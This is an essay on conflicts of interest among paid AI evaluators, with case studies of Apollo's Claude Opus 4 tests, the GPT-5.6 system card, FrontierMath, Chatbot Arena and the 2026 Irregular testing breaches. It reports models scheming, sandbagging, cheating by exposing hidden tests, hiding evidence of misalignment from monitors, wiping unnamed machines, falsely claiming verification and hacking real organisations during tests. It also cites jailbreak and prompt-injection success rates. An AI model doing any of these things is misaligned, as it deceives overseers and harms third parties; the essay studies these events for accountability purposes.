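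Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the estimate was too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

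The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks miss some source of bias. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), an article about the review, lists the ways a sponsor can influence a study: affecting the question, design, conduct and analysis, reporting favourable results selectively, and putting "spin" on the conclusions.

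This kind of comparison can't rule out that companies simply fund studies of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

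Oostrom found that an antidepressant or antipsychotic appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to rank as the best drug in the trial, from a base of 39%. Trial length, dose and the kinds of patients explained little of the difference. Most of it arose because manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published when they favoured the manufacturer's own drug. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and attitudes were changing at the same time.

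This is the most worrying comparison for AI testing, because the bias didn't depend on anyone running a bad trial. A developer could mislead readers in the same way by picking among honest test reports.

The analogy with drug trials fits developers' own testing better than paid outside testing. A drug company that runs its own trial is in much the same position as a developer that tests its own model, and developers ran 68% of the evaluations cited in system cards. An outside firm at least has its own name on the result. Drug trials also usually compare a product with another product or a placebo, while an AI test may have no natural comparison, which gives the tester more choice in how to describe the outcome.

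### Differences between those industries and AI testing

In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms submitted 340 reports, or about eight each, so losing one factory would usually have done a firm limited harm. An AI testing firm whose main clients are two or three frontier developers would be hurt more by losing one. But Gujarat factories could choose among dozens of auditors, whereas if only a few firms can build a realistic closed network for cyber tests, a developer that fires one over a harsh report may struggle to replace it. It isn't obvious whether the greater harm from losing a client outweighs the lower chance of losing one.

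Pollution readings are easy to check. In Gujarat, staff from an engineering college took a second reading at the same pipe with the same equipment and compared it with the auditor's. Failure rates for AI models vary far more from one test to the next. If a second team finds a failure rate of 8% where the first found 2%, the first team may have softened its report or may just have had less skilled attackers. This ambiguity gives a dishonest tester an excuse and makes it hard for an honest one to prove its innocence. The Gujarat back-checks were also much cheaper, at about $180 per factory per year according to Duflo and colleagues, while repeating an AI red-teaming exercise could take experts several weeks.

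A client can repeat a reported attack from its transcript, so an outside check could fairly easily catch a tester that invents faults. It would have much more trouble catching a tester that didn't look very hard, because there is no transcript of the attacks the firm didn't try.

The penalties also differ. An auditor in Gujarat could lose its certificate for a false report, and a factory could lose its electricity for breaking the pollution rules. AI testing firms generally have no licence to lose, and someone harmed by a model would probably struggle to sue one over a cautious sentence in a system card. But the threat of punishment did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest under the old system, when hardly anyone checked their work.

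Legal pressure can also make an evaluator too cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a US financial reform law, exposed credit rating agencies to more lawsuits. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that the agencies then gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative to investors. An AI testing firm that feared lawsuits might call every model dangerous, which would protect the firm but wouldn't help anyone choose between models.

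Accurate reports also need someone to act on them. Alongside the audit trial, the researchers arranged for some factories to receive more than twice as many government inspections. The regulator issued more citations to these factories, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest an inspection was still several steps from a real penalty. A confidential report to a developer may be even further from one, unless the developer chooses to act.

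AI testing has one advantage over the other industries. Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can test it, including academics, government institutes and competing firms, whereas a customer can't easily run its own clinical trial. If a paid firm reports that a model resists nearly every attack and outsiders break it within a week, people will notice. This check works best for tests of safeguards on public models. It helps much less with tests of the version without safeguards, which stays private. A firm may also be able to blame any difference between its results and those of outsiders on later changes to the model.

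More testers don't help if they are all competing for the same client's money. Becker and Milbourn (2009) found that when a third agency took a significant share of a bond rating market that two had dominated, ratings became friendlier to issuers and less informative. A developer that can choose among five firms might drift towards the gentlest. Rivals keep a paid tester honest only if they can test the model without needing the developer's business or permission.

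### Whether reputation is enough

The usual defence of paid evaluators is that their business depends on their credibility. A testing firm caught protecting a client would lose the clients who pay for its good name, so it has a financial reason to be honest.

There is some evidence for this among rating agencies. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2004) examined about 2,000 rating changes and looked at how far the bond market had anticipated the downgrades. If an agency delayed bad news to please an issuer, investors would have more time to work it out and sell. Covitz and Harrison concluded that the agencies' concern for their reputations outweighed the conflict of interest. That doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about S&P, since an agency could be slightly generous when it first rates a bond and still be prompt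 to downgrade it later.

This defence became harder to believe in the 2008 financial crisis, when mortgage investments that the agencies had rated as excellent collapsed. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) used a mathematical model to test the agencies' claim that they would never have risked their reputations by being lax, and found that it holds only under certain conditions. The inequality suggests that reputation may restrain an AI tester more if it has plenty of other business to lose and outsiders have a good chance of catching it, and less if one client provides most of its income or the test is so new that nobody knows what a good result looks like.

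It also matters who thinks well of a firm. Under Gujarat's old system, an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work, because factories hired the auditors. In AI testing, frontier developers do most of the hiring, and they may care about discretion and technical skill as much as public candour. But governments that use a firm's methods, and companies that buy its security products, have good reason to prefer a tester that finds problems. Gray Swan's sales to ordinary companies and Scale's work for governments could therefore make honesty more valuable to both firms, even though this business creates its own conflicts of interest.

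A firm can also protect its reputation without being accurate. An article on the economics site VoxEU argues that an agency that worries about its reputation won't necessarily provide reliable ratings. The agencies that issued more false warnings after Dodd-Frank are an example. In AI testing, the safest course for a firm may be to stay close to what other testers have already reported, because a mistake is less embarrassing when others have made it too. A firm that did this would be least useful when it had found something everyone else had missed.

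### Alarming results as publicity

Some critics worry instead that AI evaluations make models look too impressive. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that developers can benefit from frightening results. If a tester finds that a model can scheme against its users or help with a cyberattack, that also suggests the model is very capable. A developer trying to persuade investors that it is close to human-level AI may be happy to have an outsider report this.

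Developers can encourage such results without asking for them, because they decide which evaluators get access and which findings to feature in the system card. Frightening results also get more attention from journalists and social media users than dull ones. Leicht thinks this pushes evaluators towards tests of what a model can do and away from tests of what it tends to do. A headline saying that a model tried to deceive its testers attracts almost as much attention if it happened in 1% of runs as in 50%, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

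Evaluators may have a business reason to warn about AI risks, since laws requiring testing would bring them more work. Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher who was involved with both Gray Swan and the drafting of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it.

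Leicht makes a plausible case about incentives, but he doesn't count results or show that any evaluator exaggerated one. He was also writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, and he relied on the fact that alarming results seldom affected a release. If a high score forces a developer to add safeguards or delay a launch, the publicity has a drawback for the developer. The argument is therefore strongest for results that sound dramatic but fall below the level at which the developer has promised to act.

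The publicity argument and the worry about softened reports are compatible, because they mostly concern different tests. A developer may welcome a finding that its model is very good at hacking, but it gains nothing from a finding that an unskilled user can talk the model out of its rules. If both pressures were at work, paid firms would tend to report both higher capabilities and stronger safeguards than independent testers do. Researchers could look for that pattern by giving paid and unpaid testers the same model version, tools and amount of time. They would need the developer's cooperation to test versions that aren't public. They would also have to see the paid firms' unpublished results, since most of the bias in drug research came from leaving results unpublished.

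## What paid evaluators have published about their clients

Paid evaluators have published some harsh findings about their clients, and one recommended that a client not release its model. Payment therefore doesn't always stop evaluators from publishing criticism, but it could still lead them to soften their reports. A developer does itself little harm by publishing criticism of a fault it has already fixed, and outsiders can't count the reports that stayed private.

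### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic brought in Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Anthropic writes in the model's system card that it "contracted with" Apollo, but doesn't mention a fee. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published six months after the card, Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo was therefore probably paid for this job, though neither document confirms it.

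Apollo put the model snapshot in situations where deception would help it reach a goal. In most of the tests, its instructions told it to pursue that goal "at any cost". The snapshot schemed more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. It sometimes kept lying when testers asked what it had done. It also deliberately scored low when it had information that a high score would get it withdrawn.

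Apollo thought none of these attempts would have worked in practice and the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It still advised Anthropic against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

Anthropic published this advice and agreed with much of the criticism. Its staff had already seen similar behaviour, which they blamed mostly on the model's tendency to obey harmful system prompts (system prompts are the standing instructions a business gives a model). They found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts. Anthropic didn't think this was the sole cause and changed its training in several ways. It reports that the finished model very rarely obeyed harmful system prompts.

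Anthropic also questioned how realistic the tests were. The scenarios used toy names such as "SocialMedia Co.", and none gave the model an ordinary instruction to be helpful and honest. But Anthropic called the increase in deception since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model when it published the card, and relied on its own tests of similar scenarios to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. Readers therefore had only Anthropic's word that the fault Apollo reported had been fixed. One contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again for the final version, but thought other companies were far worse because they neither admitted such risks nor did much about them.

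Apollo Research later compared the two versions and published the results in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), four weeks after the model's release. Apollo found significantly less scheming in the released version, which supports Anthropic's claim. But Apollo needed Anthropic's permission for the comparison, and a developer has a strong incentive to permit one that makes its fixes look effective.

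The Opus 4 case is good evidence that a contracted evaluator can tell its client not to release a model and see that advice published. It is weaker evidence of what happens when following the advice would hurt the client's business. Anthropic's staff already knew about the problem, the snapshot wasn't the version on sale, and the account of a fault found and fixed reflected fairly well on the company. A finding, a week before launch, that the finished model was unsafe would have been a much harder test.

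Apollo also had less to lose than an ordinary firm, because it was then part of a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a $2,178,700 grant to it. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it had raised money from investors and was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) gives the growing demand for its tests as one reason. But its bluntness about Opus 4 didn't drive away other developers. In August 2025 Apollo Research's *Scheming research* listed 26 evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 and reported that the model behaved deceptively in some scenarios.

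### Findings by commercial firms in 2026

On Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to obey an attacker's hidden instructions when extended thinking, one of its main features, was on. Extended thinking lets the model reason at length before it answers. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the model's system card, reports that attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time with the feature off and 21.7% with it on.

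Anthropic disclosed the result but said that its other prompt-injection tests hadn't reproduced it and that it was still investigating. The effect may not be general, since Kimi K2 was slightly safer with reasoning on in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest. But the result Anthropic disclosed concerned a current feature of the released model, and the company couldn't say that it had fixed the problem, so it is better evidence than the Opus 4 case that a developer will publish bad news based on a commercial firm's work.

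Irregular also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that during this work the model found several zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. One let users of a widely deployed database change and delete data they should only have been able to read. Another let a malicious phone app read other apps' private data.

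This is bad news for anyone who runs that database, but not clearly for OpenAI, which sells the model partly as a tool for finding such flaws before criminals do. A developer could also comfortably publish Irregular's findings that the model still struggled against well-defended targets and that GPT-5.5 could already find the most severe of the flaws.

### The outside testers of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes work by five named organisations and four unnamed ones, which allows a rough comparison of different kinds of tester. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it paid any of them. METR states on its website that it takes no compensation for its evaluations.

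| Tester | Legal form | Payment | Main adverse finding | Separate report mentioned in the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Company | Not disclosed | Model found unknown flaws in widely used systems | No |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Not disclosed; Apollo generally charges | Model often misjudged what a test was for; no substantial rise in scheming risk | No |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Not disclosed | Model could substantially help some people misuse biology | No |
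| METR | Nonprofit | None, according to METR | Model cheated too often for a robust measurement | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Not disclosed; publicly funded | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing | No |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | Unknown | Not disclosed | None described | No |

SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks, tested early versions of GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's biological content filters off. It thought the model could substantially help wet-lab experts with little computational experience. One version reliably found a known but inconvenient way around a commercial system for screening DNA orders. OpenAI was already treating the model as high-risk in biology, so this finding didn't contradict its own assessment.

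The closest comparison is between the British institute and the four private organisations, because they all attacked the same safeguards. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see immediately whether OpenAI's filters had flagged an attack.

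OpenAI says the private organisations began testing on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month, and that it dealt with everything they found before launch. Its brief account doesn't include the number of jailbreaks or how long they took to find.

By its account, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round so far, often within hours, and the attacks didn't seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI worked to block the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected that more testing would reveal similar ones.

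A customer who read only the first account might think that the known holes were closed and few remained. The second suggests that a skilled team would soon find another. OpenAI wrote both summaries, so the difference does not show that the private firms softened their reports, though it is what one would expect if they had. The private organisations may have given the same warning, and OpenAI may have left it out. The institute may also have had better attackers, or more influence over how OpenAI described its work. Only the private organisations' own reports could settle this.

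OpenAI says it likes to use organisations that have tested its models over many launches. They know its rules and safeguards, and they can build on attacks that worked before. This is a sensible way to find more faults in a limited time. If OpenAI pays these testers, the repeat work also gives them future business to protect.

On hacking ability, however, Irregular reported a smaller improvement than the British government's institute did. This is evidence against the idea that paid firms exaggerate what models can do because dramatic results are good publicity. Irregular judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be on a par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. On its long attack scenarios, the newer model succeeded 28% of the time, about three percentage points more than the older one. The British institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven out of ten attempts,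 compared with two out of ten for GPT-5.5.

Neither result is precise enough to support much of a conclusion. If two models were equally capable, a gap at least as large as seven against two would still appear about 7% of the time. Irregular also ran a set of harder challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 out of 197 (9.6%) and GPT-5.5 solved 11 out of 205 (5.4%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The two testers also built different networks, so they could both be right.

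Apollo reported the most favourable results on whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in the new model. OpenAI itself published a less favourable result than Apollo's, finding that the new model reasoned more than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded or monitored. The three findings concern slightly different behaviours, and Apollo warned that its lower figure might mean only that the model's suspicions had become harder to see.

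### METR's report and OpenAI's summary of it

METR is the only one of these testers whose own report OpenAI mentions in the card, so readers can check the card's summary against the original. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. On METR's usual test setup, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. In one case, its interim submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work.

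METR's published estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated the cheating, and each is uncertain. The 11-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The 71-hour estimate excludes the attempts that involved cheating, which left no data for several of the long tasks, so its interval is 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than a year of continuous work, which makes this estimate close to useless. The 270-hour estimate is well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

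OpenAI's summary accurately reports that the model cheated unusually often, that the result depends heavily on how one treats the cheating, and that METR didn't consider the measurement robust. It omits all three estimates. OpenAI also suggests, as METR doesn't, that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following, along with training meant to make the model more persistent.

METR's own description was more critical, listing concealing misbehaviour alongside cheating among the model's undesirable tendencies. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR also warned that if later models showed less visible misbehaviour, the reason might be that they had learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's summary of the report omits both the concealment and the warning.

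OpenAI does disclose other faults elsewhere in the card, including that GPT-5.6 Sol wiped three virtual machines the user hadn't named and claimed to have verified an equation when it hadn't. But the comparison shows how much can change between an evaluator's report and a client's summary, even when the evaluator is unpaid and the client links to the original. For the other testers in the table, readers of the card have only OpenAI's summary.

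METR wasn't especially harsh, either. It saw GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as reassuring, because OpenAI had evidently caught and reported it, and would probably catch something worse. It concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it suspected that some bad behaviour remained undetected. A mild report from a paid firm is therefore not a sign of bias on its own, since unpaid evaluators such as METR write mild reports too.

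Unpaid testers can also give different impressions of the same model. The British institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of its cyber test samples, slightly less than the 15% for GPT-5.5. Someone who read only these figures might think cheating was becoming slightly rarer, but METR had just recorded its highest rate yet. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which could explain some of the difference. If two testers that take no money from the developer can differ this much, a similar gap between a paid and an unpaid tester would be very weak evidence that payment affected the results.

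### Reports that nobody outside can read

Apollo's advice and Gray Swan's result are findings that reached print, and a list of such findings can't show how often bad ones are withheld. Suppose that paid evaluators had published ten harsh findings in a year. If they had made only ten, payment would seem harmless. If they had made forty, clients or testers would have kept three-quarters from the public. The published record would look the same in both cases. (These numbers are invented.)

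Softening is just as hard to detect, because drafts stay private unless a leak or legal investigation reveals them. There is some evidence that clients ask for control over what evaluators publish. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does some paid consulting for developers, writes in *We are committed to transparency* that it has turned down contracts restricting its right to publish. It doesn't name the clients, and another evaluator may have accepted the same terms.

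### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Contract terms can also hide the payment itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems for testing AI models. That December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Most people, including some of the mathematicians who had written the problems, learned only in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

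Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in a public reply to critics that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who funded the work or OpenAI's access to the problems. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but he said the agreement was verbal.

Access to the problems could have helped OpenAI even if it didn't train on them, for instance by showing its researchers which kinds of mathematics to work on. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the problems improperly. OpenAI ran the December test itself. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had announced, and Epoch used a different selection of problems, so the gap between the two scores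 doesn't show cheating.

Epoch responded by publishing an account of the arrangement and setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. A model that had memorised the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50, so Epoch could check for misuse. Epoch has also promised to disclose industry sponsorship, which addresses the secrecy. But the promise binds only Epoch, and OpenAI's later supplier terms still make contract terms confidential.

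In this case, OpenAI's payment didn't lead Epoch to soften a finding. Epoch wrote hard problems, and every developer's models did badly on them at first. The harm was that readers judged o3's score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see the answers.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also gain an advantage through access to an evaluator's platform, without paying for a report. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a ranking that developers advertise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and then publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

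This helps a developer even if none of the versions is better than the others. Votes depend partly on luck, so scores vary around a model's true quality. With 27 equally good versions, the luckiest would on average score about two standard deviations above its true level. If the standard deviation was 10 points, the developer could pick a version that scored about 20 points too high. A small developer that tested only one version would not get this boost.

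Large developers also received far more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data from the site's votes, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test with questions similar to the site's. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete in the ranking, so they had an interest in the result too.

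LMArena disputed some of the figures and denied that it favoured anyone. It said that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that one that submitted more versions wasn't treating the others unfairly. It also argued that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which should gradually correct a score that was too high by luck. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of luck, but it doesn't address the training data. A new model also gets most of its publicity in its first few days, before new votes have had time to correct its score.

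The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in LMArena's public ranking was tuned for conversation and wasn't the one people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its rules.

The site began as a university research project, and its founders turned it into a company in 2025. That September it began selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers. Like Scale AI, it now earns money from some of the developers it ranks, and those developers may see private testing as something they have paid for. Singh and colleagues had proposed limiting how many private versions each developer could test and banning the withdrawal of scores after submission.

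## The Irregular incidents of 2026: one testing firm, four developers

Irregular tests models' hacking ability in simulated computer networks. Through an error by the firm, some of these networks had a live internet connection, although the models were told there was none. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to break into real organisations' systems. Irregular and its four competing clients then had to decide how much to tell the public.

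### Breaches that nobody noticed

The earliest known breach, by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took place in January 2026. Three more Anthropic models broke into real systems from April onwards, and Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. OpenAI and Meta gave no dates when they announced theirs.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post from August, describes one of the tests, which examined whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a company, built a network for it and gave the model the target's internal addresses. They normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known website. The models usually stayed inside the imitation network, but in a handful of runs they looked for the company on the internet, found the real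 website and attacked it.

Claude Opus 4.7 did this in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In a different scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. In a third scenario, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them. The models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Gemini also used basic techniques, guessing its way into one company and entering the other two with login details it found in a public repository, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

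Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. They were hard to spot because the logs were already full of the hacking that the tests called for. Even this low rate is not very reassuring for a firm that runs thousands of simulations before each release. If each run independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach, 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of at least one. Across four developers with 5,000 runs each, the chance would be about 86%.

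### How Anthropic found the fault

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its cyber tests to see whether Claude had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs, stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day, and had identified three incidents across six runs by the next. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

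Other accounts seem to credit Irregular. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Meta also says it heard from Irregular, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Irregular writes that it identified the problem "as part of our review".

These accounts are consistent if Anthropic told Irregular and Irregular then told its other clients. The dates support this, and Irregular wrote in its post that it contained the problem after working on it with one of its customers. Anthropic says neither company knew of the open connection before Anthropic's search. Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July, but neither Google nor Meta has said exactly which day it was told.

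Irregular therefore learned of the fault from a client, not through its own checks. The client had investigated only because a competitor had disclosed an accident.

### Irregular's account and its critics

OpenAI published its account on 4 August. One of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target, and had found and used login details for the site. OpenAI based part of this account on Irregular's unfinished investigation, so it was relying on the supplier to describe the supplier's own mistake. Meta confirmed a breach by its Muse Spark model on 5 August, after The Information reported it.

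Two days later, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that he had asked the firm whether other clients were affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details". Google was an obvious candidate, because ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had reported the day before that Irregular's website also listed it as a customer.

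Irregular published its own post later in August. It explained how the fictional company came to share a name with a real one, but gave no dates or total for the breaches. It attributed all the public disclosures to the same underlying issue, which had "originated from a single evaluation scenario". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes three scenarios, each with a different fictional setting. All three had the unintended internet connection, so Irregular may have meant that they had one technical cause. Even so, someone who read only Irregular's post would underestimate how many of its tests had gone wrong.

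The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collected the reactions of security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He also gave three possible explanations for the clash of names: human error, the obscurity of the real website, and someone registering a matching name after the test was written. The first two seem compatible, since a careless check is most likely to miss an obscure website. The third would need a different remedy, and Irregular didn't say whether it had happened.

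Woodward's more serious complaint was that outsiders could not check anything in the post. Irregular listed remedies, including more human review of models' actions and rechecking fictional names before each run, but named nobody responsible and set no deadlines. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was puzzled that a testing firm found its logs so hard to monitor, "since this is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

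The post states that the organisations harmed by Irregular's tests were notified, but doesn't say when or by whom. The Record therefore seems to have been mistaken in its criticism that Irregular hadn't said whether it had notified them.

Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, was more candid in the Calcalist interview *We still have a lot to improve*, where he admitted that the company needed to do much better. The chief executive, Dan Lahav, published an 11,000-word essay that August on where AI security is heading, but according to Bloomberg it didn't address the technical details of what had gone wrong.

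### A fourth incident, and then Google

Anthropic's search, which used an AI agent to go through the transcripts, had missed the January breach because it missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, so the number of known incidents evidently depends on how thoroughly a developer searches. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude examined 9.2 million more closely, and found nothing else as serious. In September it disclosed the fourth incident and the results of the wider search.

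Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR gets an initial eight weeks, access to a wide range of transcripts, and the right to question employees, who may share confidential information.

Google confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. It hadn't announced them earlier because it believed its safety measures had worked, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. In all three cases Gemini stopped once it detected that it had reached a real company, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. But Gemini had already entered the companies' systems by then, so only the last available safety measure worked. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and a spokesperson said it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked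 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

Google's confirmation also cast doubt on Irregular's statement in August that it had timed its post to "follow public comments from all relevant customers". Google had made no public comment by then. In September, an Irregular spokesperson said that Google's incidents involved the same fault and that the firm had told all the relevant developers in late July, so Irregular should have known in August that a fourth client was affected. Further down, the August post refers more accurately to "some of the relevant parties" having finished their disclosures, but most readers would have concluded that all the affected developers had come forward.

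### Human error, time pressure and the models' own conduct

In November 2026 Lahav gave Bloomberg the fullest explanation so far, blaming human error and time pressure. He said the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been set up as intended, and that the models had not defeated them. He called the remedy "very straightforward" and said that Irregular had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day the firm learned of it, since the first known breach had taken place about six months earlier.

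Irregular admits that it configured internet access wrongly but also blames the way its customers had set up their own software, according to Globes. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that such tests normally have internet access. Irregular sometimes wants a connection to make a test more realistic, since real attackers have one. The models' instructions, however, stated that there was no connection. Anthropic wrote its own version of those instructions, which set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information. Either company could have prevented the breaches by checking the connection before the tests started.

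The models' behaviour also contributed. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. It later withdrew much of that defence. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe, which Irregular's faulty test had exposed by accident.

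Irregular wrote that the case of the shared name revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour, but Anthropic later called Opus 4.7's conduct in that case reckless. A paid tester had described a client's model more favourably than the client did. This is weak evidence of bias, because Irregular was writing before Anthropic finished its longer analysis, and Anthropic's own first report had been mild too. Irregular also had its own reason to play the episode down.

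### Why the clients stayed

None of the four developers is known to have dropped Irregular. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in August that they were still working with it, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Nevo says the firm lost no clients and that its relations with them grew stronger. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but investors were also willing to value the company at far more than a year earlier.

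The developers may have had few other testing firms to choose from. CNBC named only METR and Apollo Research alongside Irregular as able to run advanced cyber tests of this kind. Developers therefore tightened the rules for their existing suppliers. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners who want to run an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on a test's scope, internet access and when to stop.

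Irregular embarrassed four developers and apparently kept them all as clients, so a specialised firm may be less likely to lose clients it embarrasses than its small number of customers suggests. However, a developer might forgive a technical mistake, especially if it shares the blame, and still resent a harsh report.

Nevo also told Globes that Irregular helps train clients' models to make them safer, and Google called the firm its "training partner" in its statement about the incidents. A firm that helps train a model and later tests it is partly judging its own work.

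### One error in four developers' tests

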